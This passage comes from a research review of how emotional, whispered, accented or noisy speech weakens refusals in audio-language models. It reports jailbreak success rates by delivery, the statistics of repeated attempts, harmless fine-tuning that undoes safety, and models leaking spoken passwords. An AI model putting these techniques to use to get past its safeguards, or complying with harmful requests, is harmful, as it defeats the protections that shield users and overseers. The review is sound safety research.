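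Their main target was Qwen2-Audio. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful and it contained more than 50 tokens of substantive content, not counting refusal phrases.

| Delivery | Requests with an unsafe answer, out of 95 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
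| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| Any of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Typed requests also drew 4 unsafe answers out of 95, so speech itself made no difference. Every delivery other than neutral drew at least seven times as many. These deliveries have little in common acoustically. The panicked speech was faster than the neutral speech and varied more in pitch, while the whispered speech was slower and varied less. Any marked departure from an ordinary speaking voice may weaken the model's refusals, but each delivery changes several properties at once, so the results can't show which ones matter.

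Qian and Li also compared emotional delivery with emotional wording. When they added phrases expressing urgency, anger or authority but kept the audio flat, the model gave unsafe answers to 11 of the 95 requests. It gave unsafe answers to 44 when the audio was emotional and the wording neutral, and to 48 when both were emotional, an increase that was not statistically significant. The figure of 44 overstates the contrast because it includes every request for which any of six recordings got an unsafe answer. But panicked delivery, with only one recording per request, still got unsafe answers to 38, so the voice had a much larger effect than the wording.

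A small test with human speakers gave results consistent with this. Three people each recorded the same 20 requests, and Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 25 of the 60 panicked recordings and 19 of the 60 commanding ones. Qian and Li give no figure for the same people speaking neutrally, and 60 recordings of 20 requests provide much weaker evidence than 60 separate requests would. The test makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of the synthesiser, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

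The main experiment is also limited because it used one synthesiser, mostly English requests and a model from 2024. The two researchers withheld their recordings and code to prevent misuse, so nobody else can easily repeat the test on the same audio.

### What repeated attempts do to a failure rate

For GPT-4o, Qian and Li report only the pooled result, in which 15 of 95 requests (16%) drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with about 2% for a single neutral recording. Some of that gap arises because six attempts give the model more chances to fail than one. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, so a model that fails on 5% of single recordings would fail at least once on 64% of requests over twenty attempts.

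Real failures overlap, and the table of deliveries shows by how much, since each delivery has its own rate $p_i$. If the six were independent, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer from Qwen2-Audio would be

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{6}(1-p_i)=1-\tfrac{91}{95}\cdot\tfrac{57}{95}\cdot\tfrac{60}{95}\cdot\tfrac{66}{95}\cdot\tfrac{63}{95}\cdot\tfrac{67}{95}\approx 0.88.$$

Qwen2-Audio gave an unsafe answer to 44 of the 95 requests (46%) in at least one of the six deliveries. Panicked delivery alone drew unsafe answers to 38 of them, and the other five deliveries added only six more. The 44 requests drew 166 unsafe answers in total, an average of nearly four out of a possible six, while the remaining 51 drew none. The model evidently refuses some requests however they sound, but answers others in almost any unusual delivery.

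*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics problems and in text prompts that try to get past refusals. For any single prompt, repeated attempts follow the independent formula. The average over many prompts climbs more slowly, because some prompts have a very small chance of success and hold the average down. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) turns this into a model in which each request has its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average for one attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for large $N$ the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

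$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Take $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1.9$. The average for one attempt is again 5%, but twenty attempts now give about 23%, not 64%. So two models with the same failure rate on one recording can have very different rates on twenty, depending on how unevenly the failures fall across requests.

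If a pooled rate shows that a share $P$ of requests failed at least once in $N$ attempts, the average failure rate per attempt could be as low as $P/N$. For GPT-4o that minimum is $15.8/6$, or 2.6%, barely above the rate for neutral speech, so the pooled result doesn't establish that any particular delivery makes GPT-4o less safe. The same is true of Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which Qian and Li report a pooled rate of 21.2%, giving a minimum of 3.5%. Their evidence is stronger for Qwen2-Audio because they report a separate count for each delivery.

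### Ten open models and twenty versions of each request

In their comparison of ten models, Feng and colleagues always count a request as a safety failure if at least one version of it succeeds. They prepared 20 versions of each of 100 harmful requests by varying the speaking style, and another 20 by processing the signal, for instance by adding noise or echo. Without added defences, at least one version succeeded for 45.8% of requests when they varied the speaking style and 22.3% when they changed the signal, compared with 7.1% for a single plain recording.

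The models always picked the most likely next token, so the same recording should get the same answer every time. These increases must therefore come from the changes to the recordings. But the average failure rate across the style versions could be anywhere from about 2% to 44% and still produce the pooled figure of 45.8%, so the comparison doesn't show whether a typical change of style is riskier than plain speech.

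Most of the style versions translated the words as well as changing the accent, emotion, age, gender or speed. Of the 2,000 style recordings, 283 were in English, and 100 of those were the unaltered originals, so 183 of the 1,900 altered versions kept the original words. The signal changes kept the words in every version, so they are the better test of the effect of sound alone.

| Model | Plain speech | Any of 20 signal changes | Any of 20 speaking styles |
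|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 24% | 53% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 34% | 59% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% | 66% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% |

Signal changes mostly enlarged existing weaknesses. The four models that failed on at most 1% of plain requests still failed on at most 6% after twenty attempts, while the three weakest models reached 37% to 62%. MOSS-Audio 4B is a special case because it also refused 56% of the harmless requests. With style changes, however, Fun-Audio-Chat's failure rate rose from zero on plain speech to 44%, and Qwen3-Omni's rose from zero to 24%. Translation could account for much of that, since few of the style versions were in English.

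### Emotional speech in a larger test

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the words and the speaker fixed and used many more requests. They synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, which gave 8,320 recordings. At least three trained annotators checked each recording against the text and labelled its emotion. If they disagreed about an emotional recording, the researchers synthesised it again. The researchers then tested ten models and measured how many answers were harmful. The table shows results for six of the models.

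| Model | Neutral | Emotion with the lowest rate | Emotion with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 0.1% (anger) | 0.4% (sadness) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% (anger) | 2.8% (sadness) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | 2.8% (anger) | 4.8% (disgust) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | 3.1% (sadness) | 8.0% (anger) |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2% | 21.7% (fear) | 32.2% (happiness) |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9% | 70.8% (anger) | 81.0% (disgust) |

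MiniCPM-o shows the clearest effect. Strong anger raised its unsafe-response rate to 16.9%, about five times the rate for neutral speech, while mild anger left it almost unchanged. In the other models, the effects are small or reversed. Anger drew the fewest harmful answers from four of the six models in the table but the most from MiniCPM-o, so no emotion generally weakens refusals.

The emotion study also concludes that medium-intensity emotion is often the most dangerous, but the evidence for this is limited. Medium intensity had the highest rate in five of the ten models, and each model was tested on the emotion that had already turned out worst for it. In Qwen2-Audio, medium intensity led high intensity by five requests out of 520.

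The emotion study and the matched-text study disagree on Qwen2-Audio. Angry speech drew unsafe answers to 36.8% of requests in one and 1.2% in the other. Differences in the requests and in how answers were judged certainly affect these rates. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2-Audio gave risky answers to 11.4% of the neutral-voice requests it understood, a much higher rate than either of the other studies found with a neutral voice. That rate includes risky answers that came with a warning.

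But a difference in level doesn't explain why anger multiplied the rate by nine in one study and slightly lowered it in the other. Nor does a stricter judge, since Qian and Li had the stricter rule yet found more unsafe answers. The synthesiser is a plausible cause. Qian and Li used preset deliveries from a commercial system, while Feng and colleagues had theirs imitate recordings of actors. The emotion study also gave the models a typed instruction to respond to the speech, which may have made their behaviour more consistent. Testing both sets of recordings on the same copy of the model would settle much of this, but only the emotion study's recordings are public. Until then, the 40% rate for panicked speech shows how badly Qwen2-Audio can fail under one set of conditions, but it is not a good estimate of how the model treats upset speakers in general.

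### Newer models change little on average

The strongest evidence against a large general effect comes from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presented the same harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. It tested eight model variants, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o's audio version and Qwen3-Omni, and scored each recording separately, without pooling attempts.

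In English, the refusal rates of all eight variants changed by less than one percentage point between clean and varied speech. The largest fall was in Gemini 3 Flash, from 92.2% to 91.5%, and two variants refused slightly more often. In Chinese, all eight refused less often when the speech varied. Most of those falls were below one point, but Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 88.1% to 84.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o each dropped by 2.5 points. Varied speech may therefore reduce refusals more in some languages than in others, which an English-only test would miss.

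The models that Wang and colleagues tested don't seem to share the weakness that Qian and Li found in Qwen2-Audio, at least with the voices used. An average can hide a large effect in a few recordings, but angry and fearful voices make up at least a ninth of the English reference recordings used for the varied speech. If Wang and colleagues drew evenly on the reference recordings, a 35-point drop in refusals for angry and fearful speech would have lowered the average by nearly four points. The English average showed no such drop.

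Wang and colleagues discarded every clip for which a speech recogniser's word error rate exceeded 5%, which probably makes the models look steadier than they are. The filter keeps misheard words out of the results, but it also removes the more difficult speech, and it affects some accents more than others. It removed 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, so the test is least informative about speakers whom the recogniser already transcribes badly.

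The sound of a voice matters more when a request is a close call. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy voice and 45.5% in a fearful one, and refusals fell to 41.8% when a female voice replaced the male one. Gemini 2.5's refusals rose slightly, from 65.8% in a neutral voice to 68.5% in a happy one. By contrast, Wang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Omni's refusals of harmful English requests change by only 0.1 points. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that a change of voice can alter a close decision but rarely a clear one. That would also explain why the same requests kept failing across deliveries in Qwen2-Audio.

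### Could something other than weaker refusals explain the results?

The matched-text study makes it unlikely that a model answers altered speech because it misheard the words that made the request harmful, though it can't rule this out. Qian and Li removed requests with a word error rate of 5% or more, so a single wrong word was enough to exclude a request of fewer than 20 words. That error rate came from a separate recogniser's transcript, which doesn't prove that Qwen2-Audio understood the same words. But a model that mishears a request will usually answer some other question, and the judges wouldn't count that answer as harmful.

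Tests with real voices support this. For *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), volunteers read harmful statements and requests aloud in five languages, each followed by a short typed question. *RedVox* counts answers as accidentally safe if they were harmless only because the model had misunderstood. Across the whole benchmark, 1.1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 were unsafe and 9.9% were accidentally safe. Non-native English accents made little or no measurable difference in five of the eight models. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave more accidentally safe answers when speakers had such accents. Misheard words therefore made that model look safer than it was, which is the opposite of the effect this explanation requires.

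Savoldi and colleagues also typed the harmful request and attached a recording that contained only silence or noise. Most of the open models gave harmful or borderline answers more often than they did to the text alone, by up to 20 percentage points in Voxtral, even though there was no spoken request to mishear. Apparently, the mere presence of audio can weaken refusals. If emotional speech were compared with typed requests, this effect would be wrongly attributed to emotion, so neutral speech is the right baseline.

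Judges make mistakes too, and these may account for small differences between deliveries. In the emotion study, the judge found 81.0% of SALMONN 13B's answers to disgusted speech harmful, although only 75.8% lacked a stock refusal phrase. So at least 5% of the answers contained a refusal phrase and still counted as harmful. Some of these may have apologised and then complied, and others may be judging errors. Given that disagreement between the two measures, the range of 1.2% to 2.8% in Qwen2-Audio means little. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the jump from 4 to 38 requests in the matched-text study. Its automatic judges agreed well with three human annotators on a sample of 200 answers, and even if a quarter of the 38 were wrong, 28 would remain.

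Counting refusals alone can make a model seem less safe even when it gives fewer harmful answers. When the speaker was angry, SALMONN 7B failed to refuse 91.3% of requests, up from 82.7% with a neutral voice, but its harmful answers fell from 34.2% to 22.3%. Many of its answers were compliant but useless. Aloufi and colleagues also found many answers that were neither refusals nor harmful when they tested Qwen2-Audio with a neutral voice. It refused 46.2% of the harmful requests it had understood and gave harmless answers to another 41.9%. The distinction matters less for the matched-text study, which counted only answers with harmful content.

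Some models refuse too rarely for a test to detect much of a change. SALMONN 13B gave harmful answers to 72.9% of requests in a neutral voice, so an emotional voice could raise that rate by at most 27.1 percentage points. A test can also be too easy to reveal a weakness. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's open voice model refused all 520 harmful requests in a standard test with plain synthetic speech. That result may not hold for altered speech, because Fun-Audio-Chat also had no failures on plain speech but failed on 44% of requests when Feng and colleagues tried twenty styles and languages.

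### Which voice models public tests cover

Public tests that vary the sound but keep the words have covered Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These tests are less informative about current products than they seem, because OpenAI withdrew the audio version of GPT-4o before Wang and colleagues had finished their follow-up studies. Savoldi and colleagues tested GPT-realtime-2 and the Gemini 3.1 models with natural voices, but their volunteers didn't repeat each request with different emotions or in different noise conditions.

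In the developer's own report, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the model behaved safely in 92% of sessions that put it under repeated pressure, compared with 96% for GPT-Realtime-2. Both models faced the same pressure, but the figures don't isolate the effect of a voice. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 11 had a safety evaluation with identifiable languages.

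An outside test, *InteractionBench* (2026), compares GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice system, with GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live on timing, task accuracy, whispering, volume, and whether replies stay true to the conversation. GPT-Live passed 44 of the 52 checks on whether its replies stayed true to the conversation. No public test appears to measure whether GPT-Live refuses the same harmful request equally often when it is spoken in a calm voice and in a panicked one.

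## Why refusal learned from text may not carry over to altered speech

A common explanation for these failures is that safety training uses a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. An audio-language model learns to understand speech from many kinds of recordings, but it learns to refuse mostly from typed requests and sometimes from clean synthetic speech. It may therefore understand a whispered or noisy request without having learned to refuse it.

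The encoder's training makes this plausible. Whisper learned to transcribe all kinds of internet audio, but nothing in that training involved refusing a request.

### Mismatched generalisation

The idea comes from research on text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered some harmful requests despite extensive safety training. One of their two answers was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and more varied data, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. When a request arrives in a form that the model can read but never learned to refuse, the model follows it. Both models are now old, and their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the idea is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives much the same account,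 adding that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains.

Let $C$ be the set of inputs that a model can understand and $S$ the set to which its refusals extend. The dangerous inputs are the harmful requests in $C\setminus S$, which the model understands but won't refuse. $S$ is larger than the set of training examples because refusals generalise to some extent, but how far they generalise is an open question.

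Wei and colleagues' other explanation was competing objectives, in which a request can bring the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. A panicked voice might make a model more inclined to help, but it's hard to see why a whisper would. In Qian and Li's test of Qwen2-Audio, whispering still raised unsafe answers sevenfold, which fits mismatched generalisation better. Panic raised them even more, so both explanations may apply.

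Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models won't solve the problem, and may make it worse if safety training doesn't keep pace. Better encoders could have the same effect. A model that can't make out a harmful request in a whisper gives a useless answer. If a new encoder lets it understand whispers and nobody extends the refusal training to cover them, $C$ grows while $S$ stays the same, and the model gives a harmful answer instead.

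### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model represents each request as a point with two coordinates. (The numbers are invented, and real hidden states have thousands of dimensions.) The coordinate $x$ measures how harmful the content is. The coordinate $y$ measures how much the input resembles the text and clean speech used in safety training. The model refuses when the refusal score

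$$s=0.6x+0.8y$$

is above 1.5.

| Request | $x$ | $y$ | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | Model refuses |
| The same request in altered speech | 2 | 0.2 | 1.36 | Model answers |
| A more blatant request in altered speech | 3 | 0.2 | 1.96 | Model refuses |

The alteration leaves the content coordinate at 2, so the model still has all the information about what the speaker wants. But the other coordinate drops, which moves the request to the wrong side of the line between refusing and answering, so the model answers. This movement is called a representation shift.

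Training can produce a rule that depends this heavily on $y$ if every request in safety training has $y$ close to 1. For those requests, the rule amounts to refusing whenever $x$ exceeds $(1.5-0.8)/0.6\approx1.17$, which is a sensible way to judge content, and no training example shows that the rule also depends on the sound. At $y=0.2$, the same rule requires $x$ to exceed $(1.5-0.16)/0.6\approx2.23$, so the model does not refuse a request with $x=2$. Some harmful recordings with low $y$ in the training set would have exposed the flaw.

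The blatant request stays above the threshold even in altered speech. In real models, too, a change of voice seems to alter close decisions more often than clear ones.

The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. The weights $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ form a vector of length 1, so a shift $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the shift and the weights. The altered recording lies 0.8 below the clean one and scores 0.64 less. A shift of 0.8 in the opposite direction would raise the score to 2.64 and make the refusal firmer. Knowing only that an alteration moves a request by 0.8 tells us almost nothing about whether the model will refuse.

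### Do text and speech occupy different regions?

If refusals learned from text fail on speech because of a representation shift, text and speech should look different inside the model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, looked for such a gap in Qwen2-Audio. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones in similar words, and presented both as text and as speech. Then they compared the hidden states for the harmful and harmless requests using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. This score runs from 0, for two sets of hidden states with unrelated structure, to 1, for two with the same structure. Its linear form is

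$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one hidden state minus the average of its set, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The score was 0.67 for text and 0.06 for speech. A variant that also detects curved relationships gave 0.68 and 0.14. Lin and colleagues see this as evidence of a large gap between the two kinds of input and as a reason to build a defence that takes its refusal signal from text. They suggest the gap arises because audio passes through 32 encoder layers before reaching the language model, while text enters it almost directly.

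These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each score compares harmful requests with harmless ones within text or within speech, and none compares text with speech. The formula also subtracts the averages, so it can't measure how far apart two groups are. Moving every harmful request by the same amount would leave the score unchanged. The scores do show that harmful and harmless requests are related differently in speech than in text. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, Lin and colleagues also saw harmful and harmless speech separate in early layers, whereas typed requests separated only in the middle ones. If harmful speech stands out that clearly, it should be easier for the model to refuse.

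In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same questions as text and as speech, and compared the two sets of hidden states layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the hidden states for text and speech became similar in the middle layers. That fits Foo and Lee's finding that a refusal direction computed from typed requests works almost as well on spoken ones at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. In Qwen2-Audio, the similarity was weak throughout. This gap evidently doesn't weaken refusals by itself, since Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 4 of Qian and Li's 95 requests whether they were typed or spoken neutrally. It therefore may not explain the model's trouble with altered speech.

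Even when the gap between text and speech is narrow, the model may not give the same answer to both. Hsu and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong one. The model got some questions right only when they were typed, and others only when they were spoken. In both groups, the correct answer had a larger lead in the last six layers for the version the model got right, although text and speech had looked similar in the middle layers. These were reasoning questions, so refusals may not diverge in the same layers.

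Whether text and speech representations count as similar also depends on the measure. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that in deeper layers, they point in increasingly similar directions while the distance between them grows. In the toy example, the points (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) lie in the same direction, but the second scores only 1.0 and the model answers it. Real language models usually rescale their hidden states before each layer uses them, which cancels some differences in length. Even so, a high similarity score doesn't replace testing how the model responds.

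*The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that closer alignment between text and audio also lets the weaknesses of text safety training carry over to audio.

The behavioural evidence is mixed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, refusals of plainly harmful requests carried over to speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, rejecting 92.1% of English requests in clean speech against 82.5% in text. But it protected secrets such as account numbers and passwords far less well in speech. When asked to repeat, format, check or save them, it leaked 23.9% of them in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in varied speech. Nearly all of the increase came from the move to speech rather than from varying the voice.

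Gemini's developers may have trained it to refuse harmful speech but not to protect spoken secrets. This explanation fits the results, but it's a guess. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the weaker safeguards they often found in Chinese, where safety data may be scarcer, and note that developers don't publish what their safety training contains. The open models don't share Gemini's pattern, since they leaked most of the secrets in text and did slightly better in speech.

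### How harmless training can undo refusals

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested how robust refusals of spoken requests are. They fine-tuned three open models (continued their training on a small new dataset) using only harmless data. The main set consisted of factual questions read aloud by native speakers from 11 English-speaking regions.

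The study fine-tuned only the language models and left the audio encoders unchanged. A harmful recording therefore reached the language model as the same vectors before and after fine-tuning, so any change in refusals had to come from how the language model treated them. In the toy example, this fine-tuning moves the line and leaves the point in place, whereas altering the speech moves the point. The study therefore tests how easily the line moves in the region where speech lies, rather than testing altered speech directly.

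Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 24 of 520 harmful requests (4.62%). After training on the quarter of the harmless questions closest in meaning to harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 453 (87.12%). The increase depended almost entirely on the choice of questions. A random quarter raised the rate only to 5.38%, and the quarter furthest in meaning lowered it to 3.27%. The increase was also much smaller on another set of 939 harmful requests, where training on the closest quarter raised the rate from 14.16% to 26.30%.

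A copy of Kimi-Audio fine-tuned on other harmless questions gave harmful answers to 65.58% of the 520 requests but lost only 5.3 percentage points on a reasoning test, so fine-tuning hadn't simply broken the model. It could also still refuse, since a written instruction to turn down harmful requests brought the rate of harmful answers to zero. Roh and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests that instruction made it refuse.

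Their explanation is that these models inherited their refusals of speech from text training, and that no one reinforced them with spoken examples. The study didn't vary the original safety training, so this is an assumption. Earlier work cited by Roh and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals in text models, so fragile refusals alone don't prove that safety training covered speech poorly.

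A comparison between two models gives more direct evidence about coverage. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests, once as recordings and once as transcripts. Both models build on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but their connectors differ. Audio Flamingo 3's compressive connector squeezes the encoder's output into a narrower region. Roh and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Omni as a pass-through design, which passes the output on almost unchanged.

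| Model | Connector | Before | Trained on recordings | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Compressive | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Pass-through | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Training on recordings weakened refusals more than training on text did in the model with a compressive connector, and the reverse was true in the pass-through model. Roh and colleagues argue that the compressive connector places speech far from the region where the model learned to refuse. Training on speech then weakens refusals where they are already weak, while training on text does not affect them. In their account, text and speech overlap in the pass-through design, so both kinds of training disturb the same refusals, and text does so more directly.

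This is a reasonable account of the reversal, but a comparison of two models can't establish it. The models also differ in their original training and in the settings Roh and colleagues used for fine-tuning, including the learning rate. The account also doesn't explain why transcripts made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it was to begin with. A convincing test would attach both connectors to otherwise identical models.

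### Noise in the training data

Roh and colleagues also repeated the most damaging Kimi-Audio experiment with noise mixed into the training questions, using café babble in one version and city traffic in the other. The words of the questions stayed the same.

| Training data for Kimi-Audio | Unsafe answers, 520 requests | Unsafe answers, 939 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.62% | 14.16% |
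| Clean recordings | 87.12% | 26.30% |
| With café noise | 0.96% | 11.18% |
| With traffic noise | 18.46% | 14.70% |

Each noise prevented most of the damage. Café noise left the model slightly safer than it had been before fine-tuning, while traffic noise left its rate on the 520 requests four times as high. Yet the two noises had moved the recordings' embeddings, the vectors that represent them, by similar amounts. Roh and colleagues measured an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of 0.12 for café noise and 0.14 for traffic noise, equivalent to angles of about 28 and 31 degrees.

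Similar distances don't mean that the noises moved the recordings to the same place, because two vectors can each be 30 degrees from a third and almost 60 degrees from each other. Roh and colleagues suggest that the direction made the difference. The harmful test requests all came from one synthetic voice speaking alone. Clean training questions, also spoken by one person at a time, may lie close to them, so a model that learns to answer the questions may also learn to answer the harmful requests. Café noise contains many voices and may push the training questions away from the harmful requests. Traffic noise adds no other speakers, so the questions may stay closer.

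That is a guess about direction based on a measurement of distance. Roh and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it covers one model and one noise of each kind. The gap of 17.5 points between café and traffic noise could also be partly luck. When they trained Kimi-Audio on randomly chosen clean questions, the unsafe-response rate was 5.38% with a quarter of the data, 2.88% with half and 32.69% with three quarters, a swing of about 30 points for no obvious reason. The fall from 87% is harder to attribute to luck, although noise may also have made the questions harder to learn from. Testing the idea about direction would require many noises that move the recordings equally far, and a measurement of whether each moves them towards or away from the harmful requests.

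Only the training data contained noise. The harmful test requests were clean, so the result doesn't mean that a model is safer when its user is somewhere noisy. When Lin and colleagues added noise to harmful requests, Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answers fell from 51.6% to 27.2%. They attribute the fall to the model no longer understanding the speech properly, so it doesn't show that the model became better at refusing.

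### What would support or refute the explanation

If refusal fails because safety training didn't cover altered speech, unsafe answers should be most common at intermediate levels of alteration. Lightly altered recordings are still close to what the training covered, and heavy alteration makes the words unintelligible. The drop in unsafe answers that Lin and colleagues saw with added noise would fit the heavy end of this range. But nobody has measured unsafe answers across the whole range while also checking that people can still understand the recordings and that the model can still answer harmless questions under the same conditions.

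Refusals should also hold up better for requests that are common in safety training than for unusual ones. Some evidence supports this. With clean synthetic speech, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 2.88% of requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, but to 51.6% of those from a less familiar set. Lin and colleagues attribute the low rate to the frequent use of AdvBench requests as examples in safety training. In another of their tests, altering the speech made little difference to the model's answers to such requests. With 50 recordings of each kind, the model gave no harmful answers to accented or strongly emphasised speech, two to speech with laughter, and one to unaltered speech.

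That test is hard to reconcile with Qian and Li's, which used the same model and also took its requests from standard sets. With only fifty recordings, a true failure rate of 3% would produce no failures in about one test out of five, but a rate of 30% or 40% would almost never do so. Coverage can explain both results only if Qwen2-Audio's refusals extend to accents and laughter but not to whispers and panic, and there is no independent reason to think this is the case.

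The explanation's main weakness is that it can't be tested without a way to measure coverage in advance. Researchers could label every failure uncovered and every refusal covered after seeing the results, so no result would count against the explanation. A fair test would fix the measure before playing the model any harmful requests, for example by using its hidden states to predict which alterations will weaken its refusals.

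A better test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that one learns to refuse harmful requests in varied speech and the other only in text. If both failed equally often on the same kinds of altered speech, while still understanding harmless questions in it, the coverage explanation would be wrong. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that finding the cause of the gap in reasoning requires models trained on matched data. Roh and colleagues trained copies of the same model on different data, but they varied the harmless questions and not the safety examples.

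Such a test could also rule out causes that have little to do with safety data. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni spreads its attention more widely over speech than over text. In its last layers, 90% of its attention typically covered almost four times as many positions for speech as for text. If this gives less weight to the few words that make a request harmful, more safety examples might not help much. This is also speculation so far, because the spread of attention didn't clearly distinguish right from wrong answers to the spoken questions.

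Even if poor coverage of altered speech in safety training turned out to be the cause, the harmful answer alone would not show where in the model the refusal is lost. The encoder might blur the word that makes a request harmful, which would lower $x$ in the toy example. The connector might put the request in an unfamiliar region, which would lower $y$. Or the middle layers might represent the harm correctly, and the later ones fail to turn it into a refusal.

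## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and still answers

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in altered speech for two reasons. The alteration may hide the harm, so that the model treats the request as ordinary, or the model may detect the harm and answer anyway. The repcause affects the repair, because a developer can use a harm signal that survives the alteration but has to recreate one that is lost.

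A model that gives a detailed harmful answer has evidently understood the words, but it may not have recognised the request as a kind it should refuse.

In the toy example with two coordinates, reducing the harm coordinate $x$ from 2 to 1 would lower the clean recording's score to 1.4, close to the 1.36 it reached when $y$ fell. Both scores are below the threshold of 1.5, so the model answers in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure something inside the model.

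### What a probe and the refusal words should show

The usual tool is a linear probe, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If altering the speech hides the harm from the model, the probe should do little better than chance on the altered requests that the model answered. If the model detects the harm but still answers, the probe should do about as well on those requests as on clean speech.

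The probability of refusal words such as "I'm sorry" should be low in both cases, since the model answers the request in both, so it is informative only alongside the probe's result. On the simplest reading, a low refusal probability would suggest that the model missed the harm if the probe fails to detect it, and that the model recognised the harm but still answered if the probe succeeds.

Text models can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful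 requests that it answered lay closer to the harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harm direction changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", although the same kind of push makes models refuse harmless requests. So a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful, and presumably it can also answer a request that it judges harmful.

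*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks on text models weaken the harm signal, some the refusal signal and some both. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts to a text model produced a positive danger reading at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. A model could realistically also recognise harm in speech and still answer, but these results don't show how altered speech affects the model.

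### The risk-to-refusal gap

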